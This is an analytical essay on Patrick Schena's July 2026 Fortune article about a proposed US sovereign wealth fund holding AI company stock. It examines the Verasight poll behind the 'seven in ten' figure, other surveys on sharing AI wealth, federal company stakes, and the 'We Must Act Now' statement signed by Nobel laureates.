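# The Case for a US Fund Owning AI Stock: Fortune's July 2026 Article on the Poll, the Nobel Laureates' Warning and Washington's $27 Billion in Company Stakes

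## What the article argues

In the summer of 2026, US politicians, AI companies and economists were debating whether the public should own part of the companies that build artificial intelligence. In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, Patrick J. Schena (2026), who teaches finance at Tufts University, asks whether the federal government should hold AI stock in a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund with set rules for what goes in and what may come out. He wrote the article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, and Fortune republished it on July 31, 2026. Schena thinks such a fund could be a start but doubts that Washington could run one well.

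Schena wrote the text, but Fortune wrote the headline, which ends "Bernie thinks a sovereign wealth fund may be the answer." This refers to Vermont senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would create such a fund. A hurried reader could think the laureates had endorsed it, but Schena never claims that, and none of the lines he quotes from them mentions a fund. The website New England Diary ran the same text under a plainer headline, *Will a federal fund of AI stocks be good for most Americans?*, and misspelled his surname as "Shena". Otherwise the two versions differ only in minor style choices ("7 in 10" for "seven in 10") and in a disclosure at the foot of the New England Diary page that Schena has no financial interest in the subject and that Tufts helps to fund The Conversation's US edition. The Conversation must have published the original between July 13, the date of the latest event Schena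 mentions, and July 31.

Patrick Schena of Tufts University has co-headed SovereigNet, a network on sovereign wealth at the university's Fletcher School, since 2009 and has 30 years of experience in the finance industry, according to his faculty profile. His judgment should therefore carry more weight on how a fund ought to work than on whether AI will take people's jobs, where he mostly relies on what others have said.

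### What it means to own stock

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and an equity stake is part-ownership held through shares. In a quiz for new investors, the SEC (1999), the federal agency that regulates the stock market, described two ways to gain from owning shares. If the price of a share rises from $10 to $12, the owner has a capital gain of $2. A company may also pay its shareholders part of its profits as a dividend. Neither capital gains nor dividends are guaranteed.

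The difference between a rise in share price and a dividend is large for a government that wants to spend the money. Suppose a public fund holds a million shares and the price rises from $10 to $12. Its stake is now worth $2 million more, but to spend that gain the fund has to sell about 167,000 shares. It then owns less of the company and misses any later growth on the shares it sold. A dividend of 50 cents a share would bring in $500,000 in cash, and the fund would keep all its shares.

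AI companies are more likely to offer gains through a rising share price than through dividends. Growth stocks, whose earnings rise faster than the market average, rarely pay dividends, according to the SEC's guide *Stocks*, and a young technology company is likely to be a growth stock. The guide also warns that large-company stocks as a group have lost money in about one year out of three, and that holders of common stock, the ordinary kind that carries votes, are paid last when a company goes bankrupt. Holders of preferred stock usually have no vote, but they are paid before common stockholders, both for dividends and in a bankruptcy.

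Governments can also hold rights that fall short of ordinary shares. Orrick's *Warrant*, an entry in the law firm's glossary, defines a warrant as the right to buy a specified number of shares at a specified price for a set time. *Warrants Definition and Risks*, from Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, stresses that the holder has no obligation to buy. With a warrant to buy at $20, a government gains $30 a share if the market price reaches $50, and it can let the warrant lapse if the price drops to $10. A golden share is a special share that lets a government veto certain company decisions. It may carry no claim on profits, in which case it gives the government no money to distribute.

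A government can keep such holdings in a sovereign wealth fund. The familiar example is Norway, which set up its fund in 1990 to invest its oil revenue. That fund now manages well over $2 trillion, according to the magazine Prospect. A government can also own shares without having such a fund. Schena describes these funds as having professional investors on staff, concrete investment goals, and laws that define how money comes in, when it can leave and for what purpose.

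### From the poll to the fund

Schena starts with public demand, citing a June 2026 survey in which about seven in ten American respondents said the government should require AI companies to put half of their stock into a sovereign wealth fund (a "stock transfer"). He then turns to risk. On July 13, about 200 economists and computer scientists, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned that AI could cause large-scale displacement, in which workers lose jobs or fail to find them because AI does the work.

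Third, Schena argues that public ownership already exists in the United States. Several states have long run their own funds, and since January 2025 the Trump administration has made 30 deals, worth $27 billion in total, that gave federal agencies stakes in companies such as Intel and U.S. Steel. Schena adds that in June Vice President JD Vance indicated that the White House would support extending the approach to AI companies. The objection that the American government does not own businesses is therefore out of date, but the federal stakes are separate investments by different agencies, and no fund holds them.

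Schena writes that income from the government's stock returns to the government "without any specific use defined upfront." If officials treated income from AI stock the same way, he says he sees no rule or program that would direct it to people whose jobs or incomes AI had damaged. The case for a fund depends most on this point, because if such a rule existed, the government could add AI companies to its present holdings and would have little need for a new institution.

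A sovereign wealth fund could supply the missing rule, because withdrawal rules are a large part of what defines such a fund. Schena does not say what the rule should be, and he moves between two aims that would call for different rules. In some passages, the purpose of a public AI fund (any proposed US fund that would hold AI company stock for the public) is to offset harm to workers and the economy, while in others it is to let all Americans share in the wealth. Alaska's Permanent Fund, his best-developed example, pays residents the same dividend whether or not they have lost anything, and it also helps pay for the state budget. A federal copy would meet the second aim fairly well, but it would pay a laid-off programmer no more than someone who still had a job.

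### Five questions for the government

Schena writes that the government would have to answer five questions before setting up any such fund. He poses them briefly and does not answer them, but his earlier commentary for a Pennsylvania newspaper, *U.S. sovereign wealth fund* (Schena, 2025), gives some of the reasoning behind them.

1. Would the government invest in the companies, or get their stock through taxes or some other arrangement? Sanders's bill takes the tax route, while OpenAI has proposed a fund that companies would supply voluntarily.

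2. Who would decide which companies to invest in? In 2025 Schena's standard was the Santiago Principles, 24 precepts for running sovereign wealth funds that date from 2008. A fund that followed them would judge investments on commercial merit and keep politicians and interested parties at arm's length. Even a stock transfer, which leaves little for a fund manager to pick, needs somebody to decide which firms count as AI companies.

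3. Where would the money come from? Schena went through the options in 2025 and liked hardly any of them. Higher taxes were politically hopeless, new government bonds would add to the debt and probably to inflation, the budget was already in deficit, and tariff revenue was uncertain. A stock transfer gets around this problem, since the Treasury would pay nothing for the shares. The cost would fall on the people and funds that own them now.

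4. How would the government earn income from these investments? This is the trouble with growth stocks again. A fund full of companies that pay no dividends can raise cash only by selling, and if displacement came quickly it might have to sell early.

5. What happens if the companies turn out to be uncompetitive or unprofitable and their stock falls? Schena calls them "high-growth and cash-hungry, with uncertain prospects."

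Schena's fifth question is about more than ordinary investment risk. A fund that owns AI stock can pay out the most when AI companies are very profitable, so it works as a kind of insurance if workers lose their jobs while profits are high. But competition could push the price of AI so low that the gains went to the businesses using it, and workers could then lose their jobs while the fund's shares lost value. Schena doesn't spell out this case, but it follows from his question. A fund that also held shares in other industries would be less exposed to it.

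Schena concludes that government ownership of shares would not necessarily make AI companies pay for the disruption they cause. For that, policymakers would have to agree on how to invest, manage the risks and use the income. He ends by saying that a fund "could be a start," but that making it live up to expectations would take consensus, discipline and strong governance, all of which he fears are "in short supply in today's Washington."

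He has long had this doubt. In the 2025 commentary, he recalled that he had thought a US fund "far-fetched at best" when the idea first came up, and he still wondered whether one would improve the welfare of future generations. He cited funds that had gone wrong, among them Malaysia's 1MDB, which people plundered for political and personal gain, and two Venezuelan funds that ended up nearly empty. He blamed such failures on bad governance, which he traced to politics. He also wanted a US fund to be "additional", meaning that it should back projects too large, too difficult or too slow for private investors to finance alone. The leading AI companies would struggle to meet that test, since private investors already finance them on an enormous scale. But he was writing about a fund that would invest in national priorities, and it might be reasonable to judge a fund built to share out the gains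 from AI by a different standard.

### How the idea reached this point

The events behind the article fall within two years:

- September 5, 2024: Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, calls for a US sovereign wealth fund.
- February 3, 2025: Trump, now president, orders a plan for one.
- April 2026: OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposes a "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper, which Fortune (2026) described in a June 9 report.
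- June 2026: Sanders announces a bill in an op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, and then introduces it, with a press release from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. By June 18, Fortune (2026) reported, he had discussed the plan with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.
- June 2026: the polling firm Verasight surveys 1,690 US adults, and 69% support the stock transfer. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reported the result on July 12.
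- July 13, 2026: more than 200 people, including the 16 laureates, publish "We Must Act Now", their statement on AI and the economy.
- July 31, 2026: Fortune republishes Schena's article.

Schena writes that Trump "first floated" a US fund in February 2025, but Trump had proposed one five months earlier, in a September 2024 speech to the Economic Club of New York. Fortune covered the speech that day, and *Trump just called for a U.S. sovereign wealth fund* (Schwartz, 2024) noted that he offered few specifics and no clear source of funding. Roll Call (2024) reported that he suggested funding it with tariffs "and other intelligent things" and promised that the profits could help pay down the national debt. Schena's own 2025 commentary dates the idea to September 2024 and adds that President Biden's Treasury Department had floated it too. The error doesn't weaken his argument, but Trump originally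 proposed the fund to pay for national projects and reduce debt, with no connection to AI or to workers who lose their jobs.

In February 2025, Trump (2025) gave the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce 90 days to submit a plan for a fund, but his *Executive Order 14196* did not create one either. The plan had to include recommendations on funding, investment strategy, structure and governance, and an assessment of whether the fund would need new legislation. He listed the fund's purposes as sound public finances, lower taxes for families and small businesses, economic security for future generations and American leadership abroad. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), officials described the $5.7 trillion in assets that the federal government directly holds as wealth it could use, but they did not say which assets a fund might receive.

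CBS News' *Bessent and Lutnick sent plan for U.S. sovereign wealth fund* reported that the two secretaries, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, had delivered their plan by early May 2025 and that the White House had rejected parts of it. Its sources also said that Trump had not decided how to spend the fund's proceeds. White House officials then kept the proposal from reaching Trump and turned to a more streamlined way of investing, according to Bisnow's *U.S. Sovereign Wealth Fund On Pause*, citing Bloomberg. Schena's remark that the administration has made "little progress" on a fund is fair.

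## Surveys of public support

Schena's opening "seven in ten" comes from a single question in the Verasight poll, which the firm reports in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). Verasight put 17 questions to 1,690 respondents and split them at random for the one on the stock transfer. Verasight told 849 people that "a Senator" had recently proposed a law requiring AI companies to transfer half of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public", and asked whether they supported or opposed it. The other 841 read the same text with Bernie Sanders named as the senator.

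Among the 849 people who saw no name, 69% supported the proposal (21% strongly and 48% somewhat). Among those who saw Sanders's name, 64% supported it (24% strongly and 40% somewhat). Support across all 1,690 respondents averaged between 66% and 67%, but press reports, including TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026), tended to give the 69% figure for the whole sample.

The actual bill has Sanders's name on it, so 64% is probably the better guide to how people would receive it. The 69% figure is a fairer measure of support for the general idea of a stock transfer.

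### Results by age and party

Support fell with age among people who saw no name. The table adds up the "strongly" and "somewhat" answers from Verasight's results page.

| Age group | "A Senator" | Sanders named | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 81% | 69% | −12 |
| 30–49 | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| 50–64 | 66% | 61% | −5 |
| 65 and over | 62% | 57% | −5 |
| All adults | 69% | 64% | −5 |

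Sanders's name seems to have reduced support for the proposal most among people under 30, even though they were among his keenest supporters when he ran for president. Chance may explain much of this. If under-30s made up about a fifth of each group, only some 170 of them saw each version, and the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 23 points. An odd result in one of four age groups would not be surprising.

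The party figures come from Verasight's own summary, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), published on June 29. When the question did not name Sanders, 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the transfer. Republican support was 48% when the question named him.

These figures are hard to square with an overall result of 69%. Only Republicans fall below 69, so there would have to be a great many of them to pull the average down that far. YouGov (2026), another polling firm, weights its national samples to 31% Democrats and 33% Republicans, which leaves 36% for everyone else. With those shares the average is:

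0.31 × 82 + 0.36 × 77 + 0.33 × 59 ≈ 72.6

That is more than three points too high, and rounding can't explain the difference. With Democrats at 31%, Republicans would have to make up 53% of the sample to bring the average to 69. Counting independents as members of the party they lean towards reduces the difference a little. A sample with 45% Democrats, 46% Republicans and 9% independents would average 71.

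The discrepancy may have a harmless explanation, such as a fourth group of people who named no party and mostly opposed the transfer. Or one of the party figures may be wrong. If the Democratic and independent figures are right and YouGov's shares apply, Republican support would have to be about 48% for the total to be 69%. Verasight gives the same 48% for Republicans who saw Sanders's name, though this could easily be a coincidence. The headline claim that most Republicans support the transfer when Sanders isn't mentioned depends on the 59% figure, so it needs some caution. The overall 69% looks sounder, since the four age groups average about 69%.

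The two pages also give different dates for the interviews, June 18 and 19 on the results page and "June 18 - 29" in the summary. The longer period is probably a typing error, because the results page repeats its dates and the summary itself came out on June 29. The difference matters a little because Sanders introduced his bill on June 18. Fortune reported that he had been promoting the plan for weeks, but if the shorter dates are right, people answered within about a day of any details becoming public, and few could have heard the case against it.

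### How precise the figures are

Verasight gives a margin of sampling error of 2.8 percentage points for the whole survey and notes that this includes the "design effect". Pollsters weight their samples so that answers from underrepresented groups count for more. Weighting makes a sample more representative but also makes the results noisier, and the design effect measures this added noise.

Verasight does not give the number, but anyone can work it out. A simple random sample of 1,690 people, with no weighting, would have a margin of:

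1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,690) ≈ 2.4 points

The stated margin of error is about 1.17 times that of a simple random sample of the same size. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of roughly 1.4, so the 1,690 weighted answers provide about as much information as 1,225 unweighted ones.

For 849 people, the unweighted margin is 3.4 points, and multiplying by 1.17 gives 4.0 points. Support among all adults was therefore probably between 65% and 73% for the version without a name, and between 60% and 68% for the version with Sanders's name.

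The effect of Sanders's name is much less certain. The margin of error for a difference between two groups is larger than for either group alone, because both groups contribute error. Here it is about 5.3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to a ten-point drop. The five-point drop Verasight found therefore falls just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

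The share answering "somewhat support" fell from 48% to 40%, which is more than chance would usually produce, while strong support rose from 21% to 24% and strong opposition from 12% to 15%. Sanders's name seems to have moved some lukewarm supporters to firm views, both for and against. This is only a reasonable guess, because it rests on a pattern found after the fact.

All these margins cover only random sampling error. Verasight recruits its panel through postal addresses, text messages and online advertising, and rewards members with points they can exchange for money, but it calculates the margins as if they were a random sample of the public. The firm weights by age, race, sex, income, education, region, party and 2024 vote, among other things, which corrects the obvious imbalances. Weighting can't correct the results if people who join online panels see technology companies differently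 from people of the same age, education and politics who don't join.

### What people were agreeing to

The question's omissions are a bigger concern than the sampling. Verasight described the fund as owned by the American public but did not say who would run it, what would happen to the money, or that existing shareholders, including anyone with AI stock in a retirement account, would bear the cost. It also did not tell respondents that the bill, as Sanders's Senate office describes it, would transfer the stock through a one-time tax on the biggest AI companies and have a commission manage it.

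Schena paraphrases the question differently. In his version, it asked whether "the U.S. government" should require a transfer to a sovereign wealth fund, which he explains as a "government-run fund" that invests surplus state revenues. He then writes that about seven in ten of those "asked this question" answered yes, but respondents never saw his version. A publicly owned fund and a government-run fund might be the same institution in practice, but a person who distrusts Washington could easily like one description and not the other.

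It isn't obvious how much the word "government" would have reduced support. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% of voters named big technology companies as the greater threat to the country's future and 47% named big government. In 2019 the answers were 35% and 58%. In the Verasight survey, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say in disputes over AI safety, against 15% for the companies. So plenty of Americans would accept a government role in AI. But regulating a company is different from owning half of it, and polls on ownership are more mixed.

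Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) asked about ownership in general terms in August 2025, just after the Trump administration announced its stake in Intel. It found that 23% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to take a significant stake in a private company, and 56% disapproved. That same week, The Washington Times (2025) reported a survey in which 62% agreed that the government "should have a stake" in companies that are part of national security and receive taxpayer support.

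The 39-point gap between these polls seems to come mostly from their wording, though it is hard to be sure when different firms ran them. People seem to dislike the government buying into business but like getting something back for public money. This helps explain why Sanders argues, as TNW summarizes him, that the public paid for the research and infrastructure behind AI and should share in the returns. If voters accept that argument, they will see the stock transfer as repayment. If opponents persuade them that it is a government takeover, support might move toward the Napolitan result.

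News reports changed the wording further. TNW reported that Americans backed "forcing" companies to hand stock to a "sovereign wealth fund", and warned that a question about "forced" transfers invites a particular answer. That is a fair point about polls in general, but Verasight had written "require". Webull, a stockbroker's site, named OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, though the question named no company. *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* (Cawley, 2026), on the technology site TechRadar, has two mistakes in its headline. Verasight sampled adults, whether or not they had jobs, and asked the question only once, so the poll can't show whether support is growing.

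### What a "not sure" option would change

Verasight gave people no way to say they had no opinion on the stock transfer. On three other questions in the same survey it did offer one, and many people took it:

- 33% were unsure why AI companies propose regulations for their own industry.
- 35% were unsure whether the government or the companies should have the final say on safety.
- 56% did not know enough to choose between the government and Anthropic as a judge of whether a particular AI model was safe.

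A stock transfer is an unfamiliar subject, so some of the 48% who "somewhat" supported it probably had no settled view and had to pick an answer.

A survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) suggests how much difference arguments and a "not sure" option can make. AIPI questioned 1,007 likely voters for its *AI Toplines* (2026) on June 10 and 11, a week before Verasight's poll. On many policies, it gave a sentence from supporters and one from opponents, and it let people answer "not sure". A bill to require safety tests before the release of the most powerful AI systems had 71% in favor, 13% against and 16% not sure. Verasight offered neither arguments nor a "not sure" option, and found 89% support for a similar rule, under which outside experts would review such systems before release.

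Most of that gap comes from the missing option. Among AIPI's decided voters, support is 85%. The remaining four points or so come from the arguments, the different samples and the slightly different policies.

By the same arithmetic, support for the stock transfer would have been 58% if 16% of people had been unsure and the rest had divided as they did. If a third had been unsure, support would have been 46%, with about 21% opposed. Supporters would still outnumber opponents two to one, but they would no longer be a majority of Americans. This assumes that unsure people would otherwise have split like everyone else, which is only a guess.

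AIPI's polling also shows how much an answer can depend on the alternative offered. AIPI asked the same voters about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. The ban drew 63% support when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was a set of mandatory safety measures. A campaigner could quote the first result to show that the public wants a ban, or the second to show that it doesn't.

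Verasight's question on the stock transfer offered no alternative, so "oppose" may have felt like a vote for letting AI companies keep everything. Fathom's *AI Governance*, a post about another national survey, says that ordinary polls find "areas of easy agreement" and reveal little about what people would give up. To find out whether Americans want a public AI fund in particular, a pollster has to offer it alongside other ways of sharing the money.

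### How a fund compares with other policies

The largest attempt to measure public support is *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP). CSAIP worked with Blue Rose Research, the polling firm of the Democratic strategist David Shor, to test 79 economic policies, including a US sovereign wealth fund, on a total of 56,000 people. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy and then had to choose a side, with no option to be undecided.

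CSAIP reports net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage against, so +40 means 70% were for a policy and 30% against. After the arguments, 61 of the 79 policies had more supporters than opponents, 48 had net support of at least +15 (about 57% to 43%), and the top dozen had +40 or more.

The center sorted its policies into four areas: taxes, income support, jobs and training, and ownership and governance. Policies on jobs and training had significantly more support than those in the other three areas. The center also found strong support for retraining people and compensating workers whose jobs AI automates. It described taxes and ownership models as the least familiar ways of dealing with the economic effects of AI.

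In the Verasight poll, the stock transfer had net support of about +37 before respondents heard any arguments. If support stayed at that level after they heard opposing arguments, the policy would rank just below CSAIP's top dozen. Ownership policies as a group polled less well, which suggests that support might fall, though a single policy can be more popular than its group's average.

*Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity* describes CSAIP as an attempt to make policy elites in Washington, particularly liberals and progressives, take the economic effects of advanced AI more seriously. One might therefore expect it to find that progressive policies are popular, and it did. But the center had no obvious reason to prefer retraining to public ownership, so its ranking of the two deserves more trust than its overall levels of support. By adding opposing arguments, the center's survey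 fixes only one of the Verasight poll's weaknesses. It still forces undecided people to choose.

Two weeks before its question on stock, Verasight showed 1,000 adults a list of seven things they might ask state or federal policymakers to do about AI, and let them tick as many as they liked (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026).

| What policymakers should do | Share who ticked it |
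|---|---|
| Tax AI companies and data centers and pay the revenue to all Americans | 39.9% |
| Provide free retraining for all workers | 37.3% |
| Make unemployment benefits easier to get | 36.3% |
| Remove tax breaks and other incentives for data centers | 35.9% |
| Tie student loan payments to employment and income | 24.5% |
| Ban the use of AI | 17.7% |
| Do nothing | 8.7% |

Some respondents who didn't tick the tax might still have agreed to it if asked directly, so the 39.9% doesn't mean that 60% opposed it. The tax wasn't a clear winner either, since the top four ideas were within four points of each other. The stated margin of error of 3.1 points is for a simple random sample of 1,000 and doesn't account for weighting. With the same design effect as the later survey, it would be closer to 3.7 points.

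The list did not include a stock transfer. The leading idea, a tax, is similar in that it would also take money from AI companies and share it among the public, but it would raise cash each year without the government owning anything. If many supporters of a public fund have something like this tax in mind, they may care much more about the payment than about the shares.

Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* supports this reading. The nonprofit, which studies how companies behave, found that 65% of Americans thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate, including 75% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans and 57% of independents. When it asked how to share the wealth, almost every group put a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits first. The exception was the youngest adults, who leaned towards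 public stakes, funds and share transfers, along with retraining and AI safety. This fits the Verasight poll, in which 81% of under-30s supported the stock transfer.

The public broadly likes the goal of a public AI fund, but most groups would rather reach it another way. Public ownership gets more support when pollsters ask about it in the abstract. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports views on a future in which people no longer need to work for pay. A plurality said every citizen should own an equal share of robots and AI systems, and even more wanted AI companies' profits shared with the public. Trump voters were slightly more likely than others to prefer private ownership. Ramamurti adds that such a world is not imminent and may never come. It seems easier to support equal ownership in a hypothetical future than to vote for taking half of a company's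 shares now.

Survey results differ on who should get the money. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked voters about taxing AI companies to pay for various programs. Support was 74% for training displaced workers, 74% for creating jobs and 70% for better unemployment insurance, but only 59% for a basic income for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported in May that workers in a Milken Institute and Harris poll wanted help getting through the transition rather than "a check to sit it out". They supported wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. But cash for everybody came first in both Just Capital's survey and Verasight's list.

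Some of this difference must come from the wording. "Universal Basic Income" is an old and divisive label, while a payment from AI profits sounds like a share of something. The surveys don't settle whether to compensate people harmed by AI or pay everyone, a choice Schena leaves open.

### What support predicts about votes and law

Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reported on an October survey of more than 7,300 adults that the research firm CivicScience conducted for Axios. Its index of overall sentiment about AI stood at 42 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is more negative than positive. People expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. A public AI fund would be most useful in roughly that future, because it would have high profits to share and many people would need the money. However, the six statements in the index are about what people expect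 from AI, not what the government should do.

Such concern doesn't necessarily decide how people vote. In a January 2026 survey of 8,559 people, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues. It had risen more than any other issue over the previous year, so the ranking may already understate its importance, and AI could come to influence which candidates people choose. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, an article on the firm's polling, put AI ahead of guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue. In the Verasight poll, 72% agreed that AI would lead to fewer job opportunities, but 63% said AI companies had made no difference to their personal finances.

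When the question did not mention Sanders, only 21% strongly supported the stock transfer, while 48% somewhat supported it and 12% strongly opposed it. A campaign against a bill would naturally target the 48%. AI companies and their shareholders would have strong reason to pay for such a campaign because they would have a great deal to lose, while each supporter could expect only a small share of the gain.

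Even firm, bipartisan support doesn't make Congress act quickly. One bill in AIPI's June poll would protect employees of AI companies who report safety risks. It had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor but was still pending in Congress at the time. After reading arguments on both sides, 69% of voters supported the bill, including 70% of Republicans, and 14% opposed it. This is stronger evidence of support than the 69% for the stock transfer, because respondents could answer "not sure" and had read an argument against the bill.

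TNW said in July that Sanders's bill would not pass this Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so someone would then have to reintroduce it. The party figures, if roughly right, give some idea of where votes could come from. In November, Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) described two possible coalitions. One would join progressive Democrats to populist Republicans who want to curb the big technology companies and slow AI development. The other would bring together pragmatists from both parties who want to strengthen American leadership in AI and speed up its adoption. A forced transfer of half the industry's stock would fit the first group's aims much better, and it would need many Republicans in Congress to act on a view that about half of Republican respondents shared in the Verasight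 poll.

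## The economists' statement

Schena's second piece of evidence is an 88-word text from experts, "We Must Act Now" (the Statement). He cites it to show that large-scale displacement is a danger worth planning for. It is short enough that readers can easily check how far it supports him.

### The text, sentence by sentence

The statement, which appeared in full in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), has four sentences and begins, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The other three sentences are conditional on that possibility. The ten-year period applies only to the power of AI systems. The signatories gave no date for any effect on the economy, which could come later if businesses are slow to reorganize around the technology.

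In the second sentence, they write that this "could" transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". The Industrial Revolution took most of a century, so a change spread over 20 years would arguably fit that description. Anton Korinek, one of the organizers, suggested a faster change in the organizers' press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). He said that steam, electricity and computers had each given societies decades to adapt and that AI "may give us only a few years". The other signatories did not sign that comment.

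In the third sentence, the signatories warn of "large-scale job displacement" and also raise the prospect of much higher living standards. Displacement is the only risk they name, but they give it as an example, and it could occur alongside the rise in living standards.

The statement's warning depends on three conditions, and each one lowers the probability of the outcome. Suppose a signatory gives AI a 50% chance of becoming radically more powerful, a 50% chance of transforming the economy if it does, and a 30% chance of displacing workers on a large scale if that happens. The combined probability is 7.5%. Another signatory might put the same three steps at 90%, 90% and 80%, which gives 65%, and both could sign in good faith.

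The signatories use "must" only in the last sentence, where they call on economists, policymakers and the heads of technology firms to immediately start studying the economics of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also want new "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards a form that "complements humans and benefits society".

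People go from "may" and "could" to "must" whenever they buy insurance. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the chance of the loss is greater than C/L. Better employment data would cost very little, so even a 7.5% chance of large-scale displacement would justify collecting it. A stock transfer is harder to justify this way. It would mostly move wealth from one group to another, but if it also discouraged investment, the cost could be high. Its supporters would then need either a higher probability of displacement or a separate argument from fairness.

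None of the statement's four sentences mentions a sovereign wealth fund, a stock transfer or a tax. The word "institutions" is broad enough to include a fund, but it could equally mean a statistics office or a retraining agency. A fund also does not fit the signatories' stated purpose very well. They want AI that complements humans, making workers more productive instead of replacing them, which requires changing what companies build. A fund shares out the profits from whatever companies build. If it only collected returns, it would gain even when a company made money from AI that replaced its customers' staff.

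"Benefits society" can be read more broadly, and some of the organizers clearly care about who gets the money. In the press release, Erik Brynjolfsson called for prosperity "for the many, not just the few", and Ajay Agrawal said AI could either raise living standards broadly or severely concentrate wealth, depending on how people redesign political and economic systems. Sanders could agree with all of this, but neither economist proposed public ownership in the release.

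The first half of Fortune's headline on Schena's article, that 16 laureates warned AI "could displace workers", is accurate but omits the possible gains from AI. The problem is the second half, which presents Sanders's fund as a possible "answer" to people who had asked for something else.

Other outlets departed further from the text. The New Republic said the signatories believe AI "will" displace vast stretches of the workforce, in a passage reprinted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) presented the Statement as a call for regulation, a word the signatories do not use.

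Before Schena, the technology newsletter Platformer had connected the Statement with a fund on the day the Statement came out. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* noted that the signatories had made no specific request, then listed ideas for what governments might do, including a fund paid for by AI companies, better unemployment insurance, wage insurance, help with moving costs and incentives for employers to hire young people. Presenting a fund as one option among several seems fairer, since the other options would address the signatories' worry about displacement at least as directly.

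### Organizers and laureates

Four economists organized the Statement. Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Agrawal teaches at the University of Toronto, Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia on leave at the AI company Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham is a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Cunningham made the most widely repeated comment on the Statement, that "we are driving in the fog". *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Fortune's first report on the Statement, mistakenly credited the line to Korinek.

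The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn* names Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke among the laureates who signed. Michael Spence, Simon Johnson and Christopher Pissarides also signed. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and won his Nobel Prize in chemistry, did not sign. He is unlikely to have found the text too alarming, since he said in April that the arrival of human-level AI would be like ten Industrial Revolutions at ten times the speed.

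News reports disagreed on whether 15 or 16 laureates signed. Reuters counted 15 in a story published at 7:23 on the morning of the launch, which BNN Bloomberg ran as *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026). Fortune had 16 by 9:44. At noon the Associated Press also reported 16 "so far", citing the Stanford lab, in a story ABC News ran as *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The most likely explanation is that one laureate signed after Reuters had received its copy of the list. Nusca (2026) still gave 15 the next morning in *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement*, a Fortune newsletter. Schena's 16 matches the organizers' release.

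His figure of "about 200" signatories was correct only for the first day. By July 15 the total was approaching 2,000, according to Axios. The later names add little to his argument, because the case for taking the Statement seriously depends on who signed it, and most of the prominent people signed at the start.

### Signatories from AI companies

SiliconANGLE reported that nearly two dozen of the first signatories, roughly one in ten, worked at Anthropic or OpenAI. They included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar and the chief economists of both companies. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and several technology investors also signed.

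The signatures from people at AI companies may reflect inside knowledge, since these people use models that the public has not seen and know how quickly their own work is changing. Their signatures are therefore better evidence for the statement's first sentence, on the power of AI, than for the other three. They may know what next year's model can do without knowing how many insurance firms will buy it or whether those firms will then cut staff.

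The other reading is that the employees who signed have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public that summer, according to Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, a Washington Post newsletter. Their share prices could benefit if famous economists say that their product may matter more than the steam engine. But a warning about jobs makes taxes and regulation more likely, and the companies' leaders had been moving away from such warnings. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman had just said he was "pretty sure" AI had created more jobs than it destroyed so far, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had begun to describe automation as making workers more productive. So the employees who signed were not simply repeating what their bosses said.

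One organizer's role probably matters more than the number of company signatures. Korinek joined Anthropic in March 2026 and is its head of Transformative AI Economic Studies, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). He therefore helped run the project while working for a company with a large stake in the subject. The organizers disclosed this in their press release. Brynjolfsson has a smaller interest as co-founder of Workhelix, which helps organizations understand how AI is changing them.

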